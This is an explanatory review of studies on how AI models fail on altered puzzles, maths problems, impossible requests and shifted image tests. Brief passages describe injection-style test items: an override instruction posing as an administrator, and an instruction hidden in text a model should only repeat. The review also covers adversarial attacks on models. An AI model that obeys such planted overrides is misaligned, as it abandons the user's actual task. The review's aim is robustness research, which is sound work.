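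GPT-5.4 improved on HOB by 10.6 points on questions with a requirement and by 12.1 points on questions without one, so the figures don't suggest that the gain was just extra caution. The two tests differ in their questions, format and grading, and Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the difference in results to any one of these. Still, the improvement did not carry over to a more tightly controlled test of the same ability.

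Llama 4 Scout's overall score on HOB rose by 6.6 points with the same instruction. Its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions where a requirement applied, which the instruction was supposed to help with. Its accuracy on questions without a requirement more than doubled, which hid the decline.

The researchers tried three general instructions on four models: think step by step, list the necessary conditions, and break the goal into steps. The only statistically reliable gain in selectivity among the 12 combinations was 0.04, for DeepSeek R1 when told to break the goal into steps. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable, made the same model apply absent requirements 31 percentage points more often, while its accuracy when a requirement applied hardly changed.

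These results look less encouraging than Jo's, in which a template took one model from 0% to 85%. Jo's model had much more room to improve, since it failed the question every time without help. Jo also tested only a question whose right answer was "drive", so the results don't show whether the model would still have told someone to walk if the errand were buying a gift card. However, all 100 replies in the later check mentioned that the car had to be there, which suggests that the template did more than encourage driving.

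A language model used as a grader can make the same mistake as the models it grades. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a marking guide that named the original requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where that requirement had been removed. When the guide gave only the question and the right answer, GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on 480 replies. A developer who uses a language model to check a fix could therefore reward over-application without realising it.

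### Plans that cannot work

In CORE-100, one of the two options is always sensible. But *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 questions in Chinese that each ask for help with something impossible. One asks how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. Another asks how to raise the score of an exam that has already taken place. The questions contain about six distracting numbers each, such as prices and distances, which make them look like ordinary planning problems.

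To pass, a model must point out the problem early and decline to do the calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models tested, at 54.8%, and eight scored below 30%.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that models failed. They gave each draft question to a model from a pool of four. If the model detected the problem in a natural-sounding draft, another model rewrote the draft to hide the problem better. The researchers kept questions that had produced a failure and checked that the result held over five repeats. Wu and colleagues describe the benchmark as a way to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are.

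DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but scored only 14.4% on SaliTrap, tenth of the 12 models. It wasn't in the pool of models used to select the questions, so its low score can't be the result of questions being chosen because it failed them. The score is partly due to SaliTrap's grading, which gives no credit to a model that notices the problem and then does the calculation anyway, as DeepSeek V4 Pro often did.

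| Model | Objected and declined | Objected but answered anyway | Total that objected early | Selectivity on CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 68.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 57.7% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 62.3% | 0.610 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 71.1% | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 39.9% | 0.843 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 47.6% | 0.876 |

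If every early objection counts as noticing the problem, DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed it in nearly half of the questions, and GLM-5.1 did better than the official winner. Much of the official ranking reflects what models do after they notice the problem. Some users might be happy with a reply that raises the objection and then gives the arithmetic, but a schedule for carrying sand in a funnel is useless.

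DeepSeek V4 Pro still noticed fewer problems than GPT-5.4, which was far less selective on CORE-100. The question format probably matters. A choice between walking and driving prompts the model to compare the two, and one of them works. When asked for a transport schedule, the model has to think of checking whether the funnel holds sand without being prompted. The distracting numbers may make this harder, since models passed less often on questions that contained more of them. The Chinese wording seems a less likely explanation for a model from a Chinese developer, but nobody has run the two tests in the same language.

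An experiment with prompts supports the explanation based on format. When Wu and colleagues prompted DeepSeek V4 Pro to check first whether the tools and conditions in the question could do the job, its score rose from 13.4% in a fresh run to 42.5%. GLM-5.1's score rose from 25.9% to 57.4%. The models evidently had relevant knowledge that their first answers didn't reflect.

But SaliTrap has no questions about plans that would work, so it can't test whether the same instruction makes models object to sensible requests. That risk is real, given how Tülu 3 learned to deny real inventions and how one of Li and colleagues' prompts affected DeepSeek R1.

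Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that models fail by suppressing common sense they already have. Their main evidence is that four models could usually explain the problem when asked about it directly. However, they ran this check only on questions where the model had already noticed the problem and answered anyway, so it would have been surprising if the models had lacked the knowledge. They did not test the many cases where the reply never mentioned a problem.

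### Has the question been learned?

Marina Danilevsky claims in IBM's article that models have learned the original question from Reddit. This is plausible, but she cites no test, and a correct answer from a newer model wouldn't prove it. Five models answered correctly ten times out of ten within four days of Kévin's post, far too soon for the post to have entered their training data. A newer model might answer correctly for the same reasons they did.

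Opper's results only partly support her colleague Chris Hay's view that the failures come from small models and models with "thinking" switched off. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, was right every time. GPT-5.2 was wrong every time. However, Opper used each provider's default settings, which may have limited how much some models reasoned.

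CORE-100 offers an indirect check on whether models simply learned to answer "drive" to questions of this type. If they had, they should over-apply the requirement most often where an object has to be at the destination. They did so in 19% of answers there, compared with 21% to 28% for the other kinds of requirement. This gives no sign of a crude patch, but the check is weak because most of the ten models came out before the viral post and the set doesn't include the car wash scenario. Most of the models that failed the tyre question also came out too early to have learned the car wash answer, so their failures aren't evidence that learning it fails to help with tyres.

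All these measurements date from July 2026 or earlier, and developers have released newer models since, so a proper test would compare versions of the same model from before and after the question spread. Each version would answer the original question, the tyre question and the gift card question many times. If the newer version had learned only the answer to the viral question, it would improve on the car wash question but not on the tyre question. If it had learned a general preference for driving, it would improve on both but get worse on the gift card question. Only a model that had learned to check what the errand requires should do well on all three.

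## Altered puzzles and mathematics problems

CORE-100 changes one detail of an everyday errand and checks whether a model's answer changes with it. Researchers have used the same method on famous puzzles and school mathematics. They take a problem a model can solve, alter it, and compare accuracy on the two versions. The kind of alteration determines what they can learn.

- New wording, typing errors or an irrelevant sentence leave the right answer unchanged. If accuracy drops, the model depends on details that shouldn't matter. But a model that has memorised the answer will pass.
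- New numbers change the answer but leave the method the same. The model can't recite the old answer, though it can still follow a memorised method.
- A change to the deciding fact makes the usual solution wrong, so a model that recognises the puzzle and overlooks the change will fail.

### Famous puzzles with new facts

In a well-known riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fires, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for years. He should choose the lions, because they will have starved to death. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) shortened the lions' fast to three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude models still chose the lions, and one explained that lions can't survive that long without food. Lions can survive three days without food, so the explanation fits only the original riddle.

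Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 puzzles and tested 11 models. OpenAI's o3 did best on the variants, with 59.7% right, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o got 29.5%. The researchers report near-perfect accuracy on the original puzzles and say that people do much better than models on the variants. However, they give no figures for the originals and no human score on the variants, so the size of either gap is unknown.

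Some variants are also hard to interpret. In one original puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. In two of the eight possible combinations, all three walk the same way round and never meet, so the chance of a head-on collision is 6/8, or 3/4. In the variant, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the expected answer is 0. The models answered 3/4. That answer could come from a memorised solution, but the phrase is odd, and some people might also take it to mean "randomly pick a direction", the interpretation given explicitly in one reply.

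The lion variant has a different problem. The models' answer is clearly wrong, but the official answer is the room of fires, because the fire is in a fireplace. A reader could easily miss this in the phrase "full of fireplace of raging fires". The researchers revised the wording when a model found a valid answer they hadn't intended, but these two examples show that some doubtful variants remained. Scores on such variants therefore reflect both memorised solutions and reasonable disagreements about the question.

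Three people graded the answers of the six commercial models, which reduces the risk of grading errors. A language model graded those of the five open models. One of these, the small Qwen 2.5 7B, surprisingly scored 49.7%, well above GPT-4o. Grading errors alone probably don't explain this, because the automatic grader matched the human grades on about 96% of the commercial models' answers.

A newer model can solve more puzzles overall and still fail some that its predecessor solved, which the totals don't show. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 variants that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong, but failed 25 that the older model got right. The net gain of 12 could be luck. By contrast, OpenAI's o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o failed, and failed only three that GPT-4o solved.

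Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a prompt that forbade memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. The open models gained 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but four of the five stayed below 40%. The researchers conclude that developers' fixes for such failures don't transfer to changed puzzles, but they didn't compare any model before and after a fix, so their results can't establish this.

Selecting puzzles that models get wrong can further exaggerate how often they fail. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used puzzles edited to have trivial solutions. The puzzle writers had instructions to check that large models still gave the old solution and to try another edit if they didn't. As with SaliTrap, a low score on these puzzles doesn't show how often a random edit would cause a failure.

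Other researchers have given people and models the same altered problems. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes 2024 tests by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell. When they rearranged the alphabet in letter puzzles, people generally coped, but GPT models struggled more than with the normal alphabet. When they moved the blank in a grid of digits from its usual corner, people did about as well as before, but models did worse. These results at least rule out the explanation that the changes made the puzzles much harder for everyone.

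### Alice's brothers and sisters

A much simpler problem avoids most of the ambiguity. Suppose Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of models on versions of this problem with different small numbers.

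GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never right when she had four sisters and one brother. It answered each version 60 times, so chance alone would rarely shift a success rate by more than about 13 percentage points. The pattern held when the researchers told the model to think carefully or to give only the final answer. Across all versions, GPT-4o averaged 58.9%, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%, while most other models of that time averaged below 40%.

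Nezhurina and colleagues then checked whether the models lacked some basic skill. They kept the description of Alice's family and changed the question, for instance to "How many girls are there in total?" The answer is again M + 1, which also requires counting Alice as a girl. Models that had almost always failed the original question did well on these, and most of the variation between versions disappeared. So the models could do the arithmetic and identify Alice as a girl, but they didn't reliably apply these skills when the question was about her brother.

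Models that reason at length before answering did better. The researchers used three less familiar problems, about friends, cousins and colleagues, to reduce the chance that the training data had included the test. Most of the larger open reasoning models averaged between 30% and 60%, compared with under 20% for the largest conventional models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview exceeded 70%, and their scores varied only weakly between versions of the friends problem.

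This is evidence that broad training can prevent failures it doesn't specifically target. One model, s1.1-32B, learned from only about 1,000 worked solutions, unrelated to the Alice problems, and still did much better than conventional models. But the improvement was uneven, as results on the friends problem show. This problem has the same structure as the original and states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else, which removes any doubt about who counts as a friend.

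| Model | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

A score of 0.3% suggests that the last model made the same mistake nearly every time. Even o1-preview, which solved the cousins problem almost perfectly, was right less than 60% of the time on one version of the colleagues problem and more than 80% of the time on another that differed by only one number. OpenAI released all of its models in this study by January 2025, so these scores don't describe its current models.

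### When a model has seen the test

Contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions and their answers, can make the model look more general than it is. Nezhurina and colleagues published the Alice problem in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June, solved it almost every time. It also solved a version with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on a new version in which Alice and Bob are siblings, she has three sisters, he has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers she has. The answer is seven, Bob and his six brothers.

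The researchers suspected that Anthropic's training data had included the original problem, so they tested whether training on it could produce this pattern. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had almost always failed the original, on examples of the problem mixed with ordinary instructions. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% on most versions of the original, and it also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still did badly on the new problem with both Alice and Bob.

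For Llama, the fix carried over to a new name but not to a closely related problem. This resembles what Jia and Liang found when they trained a reading system on one kind of distractor. The result doesn't prove that contamination explains Claude's scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out only weeks after the problem became public, which left little time for the problem's text to enter the training data, and the new version may have been harder for the model.

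### Grade-school mathematics since 2024

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. In 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned some of them into templates for *GSM-Symbolic* and filled in new names and numbers. The new problems should require the same reasoning, but the researchers reported lower accuracy across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In another test, adding one clause that only seemed relevant reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

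Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison with 20 open models, using a statistical model that allows for some questions being harder than others. They found a significant change in accuracy for only eight of the 20. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, with the share of numbers up to a given size differing by as much as 12 percentage points between the two sets. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect harder arithmetic. They trace the remaining failures to different causes in different models, including difficulty with arithmetic and with keeping track of which quantity is which.

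Small models still lose accuracy on these variants. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that all three of its models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. In the same paper, training focused on the logical relations between quantities raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the variants from 52.9% to 79.6%, while ordinary training on worked solutions raised it to 70.7%. This is another case where better training helped with problems it didn't directly target.

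Hugh Zhang and colleagues addressed contamination differently in GSM1k, also from 2024, by writing new problems in the style of GSM8K that models couldn't have seen in training. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites this work as attributing part of the drop on altered tests to memorisation.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered 279 of the most difficult problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. They made two versions of each problem, one with a simple change that leaves the solution method intact and the other with a hard change that calls for a different method. Most models lost only a little accuracy after the simple change. After the hard change, Huang and colleagues report losses of 16.5% for o1-mini and 12.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

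The researchers acknowledge that the hard variants are more difficult than the original problems, so the drops in performance don't measure memorisation alone. But they also saw models apply a familiar method without checking whether it still worked. This happened more often when the prompt included the original problem as an example, so showing a model the solution to a known problem can make it worse at solving a changed version.

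*MATH-Perturb* also checks for contamination. Developers are supposed to train only on MATH's training problems, and a model also trained on the test problems should do better on those than on simple variants of them. Most models scored similarly on both. Earlier work had found relative drops of 58% to 80% on another altered version of MATH. *MATH-Perturb* describes the absence of such large gaps as a sign of progress, though the two studies used different models and alterations.

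The best models now have similar accuracy on the unaltered problems. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4% in January 2026, just ahead of Grok 4 and GPT-5. The company has stopped running the test on new models.

### How much change a model can tolerate

The studies so far mostly compare an original with one or two altered versions. In August 2026, Golsefid measured how accuracy falls as the changes get larger. She produced 4,473 tests from the same 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic uses. There are seven kinds of test, each with up to five levels of severity.

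She defines a model's collapse point for each kind of change as the lowest level k at which

accuracy at level k < 0.8 × accuracy on the original problems.

o4-mini got 98% of the originals right, for instance, so it collapses once its accuracy falls below about 78%. A model with a lower starting score has a lower threshold. This lets Golsefid compare how well models of different ability withstand changes.

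| Kind of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | None | None | None | None |
| Typing errors | None | None | None | Level 2 |
| New layout | None | None | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | Level 1 | None |
| Extra background | None | None | Level 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
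| Unanswerable questions | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 5 |

The two strongest models withstood every change to wording, layout and background. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the problem included irrelevant sentences. The irrelevant clauses in GSM-Symbolic, which caused large losses in 2024, may be harder to ignore because they were chosen to look relevant.

Results with conflicting instructions are harder to interpret. At the highest level, the added text is an instruction to override the task, presented as coming from an administrator. Golsefid counts obeying it as a failure, but a user who had written both instructions might want the model to follow the later one.

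For unanswerable questions, the five levels are different types of question, not increasing amounts of the same change. All four models noticed missing information more than 90% of the time. When a problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini objected only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, objected 47% of the time. Doing the arithmetic despite an impossible premise is the same kind of failure as planning to carry sand in an open funnel in Wu and colleagues' test.

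Three of the studies take quite different precautions against other explanations for their results.

| Possible problem | Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Nezhurina and colleagues | Golsefid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or harder variants | Revised some wording, but doubtful cases remain | Kept the structure fixed and added easier control questions | Used automatic checks of meaning |
| Scoring errors | People marked the commercial models | Required a fixed answer format and checked some reasoning by hand | Matched numbers; GPT-4o-mini marked the unanswerable questions |
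| Sampling noise | One answer per variant | At least 30 answers per version and prompt | Three answers per original, one per variant |
| Human error on the same problems | No solving score | Assumed the problem is easy for adults | No human comparison |
| Contamination | Changed the answers | Left out the best-known versions when testing reasoning models | Used public problems and mostly kept their answers |

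Golsefid's results for the strongest models are particularly vulnerable to contamination. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model that had memorised its answers would look stable on reworded questions. Her results show that these models tolerate new wording, but not that they work out each answer from scratch.

### Sentence patterns as shortcuts

Rewording can still matter if a model has learned to associate a sentence structure with a subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report that a model they tested answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech.

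To study this, the researchers, most of them at MIT and Northeastern University, trained OLMo 2 models on 21,606 statements of fact. The statements fell into 17 categories, such as a place's country or a work's genre, each with its own grammatical pattern. The researchers then changed the words or used another category's pattern. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model completed a prompt with the original fact, such as "France" for Paris.

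| Prompt | Pattern from the same category | Pattern from another category |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

The model gave the fact as often when the sentence meant the opposite as when it meant the same. When the prompt used another category's pattern, the model's accuracy fell by more than half, even though it had learned the fact. Zewe, in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, writes that models often gave the right fact even when the question was complete nonsense. In this experiment, the model did so with opposites, but usually not with random words.

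The shortcut was unusually easy to learn because each category in the training data had only one pattern. Evidence from already released models is more mixed. When Shaib and colleagues replaced words with synonyms and used a pattern from another task, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% to 48%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%. The researchers recommend training on more varied sentences within each subject, which would make the shortcut less useful, but they haven't tested this.

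### Altered tests of newer models

Results on a newer set of abstract puzzles suggest that alterations lower accuracy less when the original puzzle isn't famous. *A2RBench* (2026) generates its puzzles automatically, so models have presumably memorised few of the solutions. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39.8% of the original puzzles and 41.0% of the altered ones, so most of its errors had little to do with the alterations, although replacing familiar symbols with others lowered its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points.

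*AgentPerturb* (October 2026) extended the method to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It tested ten frontier models from seven companies on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with 12 altered versions of every task. All ten models did worse on the altered tasks in both benchmarks, and models with identical scores on the original tasks dropped by very different amounts. Each model attempted each altered task only once, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to have lowered all ten scores on both benchmarks.

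## Whether failures become rarer as models grow

On the altered puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 did better than its predecessor overall but worse on some variants. People who say that failures become rarer as models improve may therefore mean any of several things:

- The average error on a fixed test falls.
- The error falls on every kind of input, including rare kinds.
- No single prompt gets worse, meaning that the new model is at least as likely as the old one to answer it correctly.
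- People run into fewer failures when they use the system.

The average failure rate can fall without falling for every kind of input. The invented example below has one common kind and one rare kind.

| Kind of input | Share of inputs | Old model's error | New model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Rare | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 19% | 6.5% |

The new model makes about two-thirds fewer errors overall but twice as many on rare inputs, so someone whose inputs are mostly of the rare kind would be better off with the old model.

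If a new model does no worse on any single prompt, it does no worse on any kind of input, or on average over the same prompts. But it can still fail more often in use, because people change what they ask. Suppose a new model halves the error rate on easy requests from 2% to 1% and on hard requests from 20% to 10%. Users notice that it handles hard requests better and send more of them, so their share rises from a tenth of all requests to half. The overall error rate then rises from 3.8% to 5.5%.

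### New test pictures for old classifiers

Some of the best evidence of a general decline comes from image recognition, where researchers can run hundreds of models on the same pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They followed the original procedures as closely as possible, using the same sources and labelling instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

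One possible explanation is that developers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test pictures. If so, later models should have improved less on the new pictures than on the old ones. In fact they improved more, as the fitted lines show:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A slope above 1 means each one-point gain on the old test went with a gain of more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures are slightly harder. They could almost reproduce the original ImageNet scores when they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures.

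The gap looks different when measured in errors. The table compares the weakest CIFAR-10 method and an early ImageNet network with the model that did best on each dataset's original test.

| Test | Model | Error on old pictures | Error on new pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.3 |
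| ImageNet | Best network | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the error rate fell ninefold on the old test pictures and sixfold on the new ones between the weakest method and the best network. Progress on the old test carried over to slightly unfamiliar pictures, and the gap between the two error rates shrank in percentage points. But the best network was almost three times as likely to misclassify a new picture as an old one, compared with about twice as likely for the weakest method.

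*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and to larger shifts, such as satellite pictures from later years and animal photographs from cameras at new sites. The paper plotted each model's accuracy on an ordinary test against its accuracy on a shifted one, stretching the axes near 0% and 100% to make scores there easier to tell apart. On many shifts, the models lay close to a straight line. For the satellite pictures, the line explained 98% of the variation between models (R² = 0.984).

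Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data changed its ordinary and shifted accuracy together, keeping it on the same line. A developer who improves ordinary accuracy in these ways can therefore predict the improvement on the shifted test. The satellite test also measures a model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst, so the gains on that test weren't limited to common cases.

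Accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor guide to accuracy on the shifted test when models had to detect tumour in pictures of breast tissue. The shifted test came from a hospital missing from the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the ordinary test ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The wide spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so chance differences between runs can't fully explain it. Strong data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its pictures, narrowed the spread but didn't eliminate it. A hospital would therefore learn almost nothing from these models' ordinary accuracy about how well they would do on its own slides.

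### Beating the trend with broader data

When a line predicts accuracy on a shifted test this well, researchers can ask whether any kind of training does better than the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test.

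For example, the ImageNet line predicts that a model with 76.2% accuracy on the old pictures will get 64.4% on the new ones. ResNet-101, a standard network with that accuracy, gets 64.3%, so its effective robustness is about zero. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, also gets 76.2% on the old pictures but 70.1% on the new ones, nearly 6 points above the line. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP gets 60.2% and ResNet-101 gets 25.2%.

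CLIP learned by matching 400 million web pictures with their captions, and reached these scores without ImageNet's training pictures. OpenAI then used those pictures to fit a classifier to CLIP's internal features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. Accuracy did rise clearly on the new ImageNet pictures that Recht and colleagues had collected as a close copy of the original test.

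Taori and colleagues had compared 204 ImageNet models a year earlier. Methods for coping with artificial damage, such as added noise, gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, but training on larger and more varied data sometimes did. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, then looked for the source of CLIP's advantage. They considered the captions, the loss function, and the amount and variety of the training data, and found that variety explained most of the advantage.

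CLIP's results are the strongest support in image recognition for the view that broad training prevents failures nobody has targeted. It is less clear that CLIP generalises better from the same data, because the web images it was trained on include many sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* raises this objection. The difference matters for anyone whose inputs are missing from the web, though someone classifying sketches may not care, because the failure is gone either way.

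Pre-training on a larger dataset doesn't always move a model off the line that relates accuracy on the original data to accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from other networks on animal photographs, but the same line on satellite pictures.

### Larger models under attack

Adversarial inputs are a harder test, because the attacker looks for whatever weakness remains. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at different scales. Larger networks, more data and more computation all helped, and their best network classified about 74% of attacked images correctly. They predict that accuracy will level off at around 90%. People also classified only about 90% of such images correctly, because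 some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Scale seems able to bring networks close to human performance on this task, but slowly and with a great deal of computation.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports a less regular pattern. Size seems to help mainly when developers also train against attacks. Without such adversarial training, larger language models weren't consistently harder to attack. Larger models that received it needed fewer examples to become robust, but more computation. Attackers in the study gained more than defenders as both used more computation. The researchers extrapolate that defenders might eventually gain the advantage as adversarially trained models grow.

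### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger models have higher error rates on some tasks even without an attacker, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find examples, with a top prize of $100,000. Of the 99 submissions, eleven won a third prize, and none met the criteria for a higher one.

People agreed with the expected answers at least 98% of the time in a sample from each winning task, so the larger models weren't losing marks to faulty labels. McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

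- A larger model may have a stronger memory of common text. When told to repeat a sentence containing a typing error, larger models were more likely to correct it. GPT-4 still did this in one published example.
- It may be better at imitating bad reasoning in its training data. One task used a form of argument that people often get wrong.
- It may be better at an easier task that resembles the real one. When the researchers added "not" to ordinary questions, for instance, a model could answer as if the word weren't there.
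- It may learn a misleading pattern from correct examples in the prompt. In one task, every example bet with good odds had paid off and every one with bad odds had lost. The last question described a bet whose outcome didn't match its odds, and models judged it by the outcome.

These are all shortcuts that more capable models are better at using. The same may be true of the car wash question, where the open models' scores didn't consistently rise with model size either.

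The trend didn't always continue in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training computation of any model in the contest's main comparison. With that model included, only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, accuracy fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout.

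Wei and colleagues propose an explanation, which they didn't test. They suggest that when a question has an added "not", a small model can't answer it with or without the "not", so it guesses. A medium-sized model can answer the original question but ignores the "not", so it does worse than guessing. A large model can answer the question and also take account of the "not".

Even after the rise at the end, the large model was still no better than the smallest one on several of the six tasks, and it was close to chance on the negated questions. Prompts often helped more than size did. With a single example in the prompt, none of the four remaining tasks showed inverse scaling. When the example included worked reasoning, models of every size got nearly everything right on the argument task.

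Performance can also improve with scale at first and then deteriorate. McKenzie and colleagues report this pattern on one of the winning tasks, which tests whether a model ignores an instruction hidden in text that it should only repeat.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the contest can't show how common inverse scaling was, because people were paid to look for it. Still, so many people found only eleven convincing cases, which suggests it was unusual. The reversals make it hard to predict how larger models will perform from smaller ones, because performance on a task may worsen up to one size and improve at the next, or improve and then worsen.

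### Double descent

Average error can also rise and then fall as models grow, for a different reason. Suppose we fit a curve with p adjustable numbers to n data points, some of which contain mistakes. When p is well below n, the curve can't pass through every point, so it follows the general trend. As p approaches n, the curve can only just pass through every point. It must bend sharply to include the mistakes, so it predicts new points badly. When p is far above n, many curves pass through all the points, and ordinary training methods tend to find a fairly smooth one. As p grows, error on new points therefore falls, rises to a peak near p = n and falls again.

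Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. Later that year, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues showed in *Deep Double Descent* that it also occurs in modern neural networks, especially when some training labels are wrong. It can appear as a network gets larger or trains for longer. For some networks, adding training examples raised the average error, because the extra examples moved the peak in error to the network's size.

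Adding data from a different distribution can also have a non-monotonic effect. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues found in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2023) that adding a small amount to an image classifier's training set could reduce error on the original task, while adding more increased it. A developer who fixes a failure by adding examples from a new setting therefore can't assume that adding more will help further.

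Double descent probably has little to do with the viral failures of large chatbots. The peak in test error appears when a network can only just fit its whole training set, but a large language model is trained on far more text in its main training than it can memorise. Double descent is more of a concern when a developer trains a model repeatedly on a small, noisy set of corrections.

### Wrong answers instead of no answer

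Most tests count a reply as right or wrong, without recording whether the model avoided the question. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) sorted replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant reply could be a refusal, an admission of ignorance or text that doesn't answer the question. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text, wording each question in 15 ways.

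Larger models with more post-training answered correctly more often and avoided the question far less often, but incorrect answers didn't become rarer.

| | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Incorrect share of all replies that weren't correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 50% | 30% | 38% |
| Newer model | 60% | 5% | 35% | 88% |

The newer model is three times as likely to be right, but it also gives slightly more wrong answers. When it isn't right, it almost always gives a wrong answer rather than no answer.

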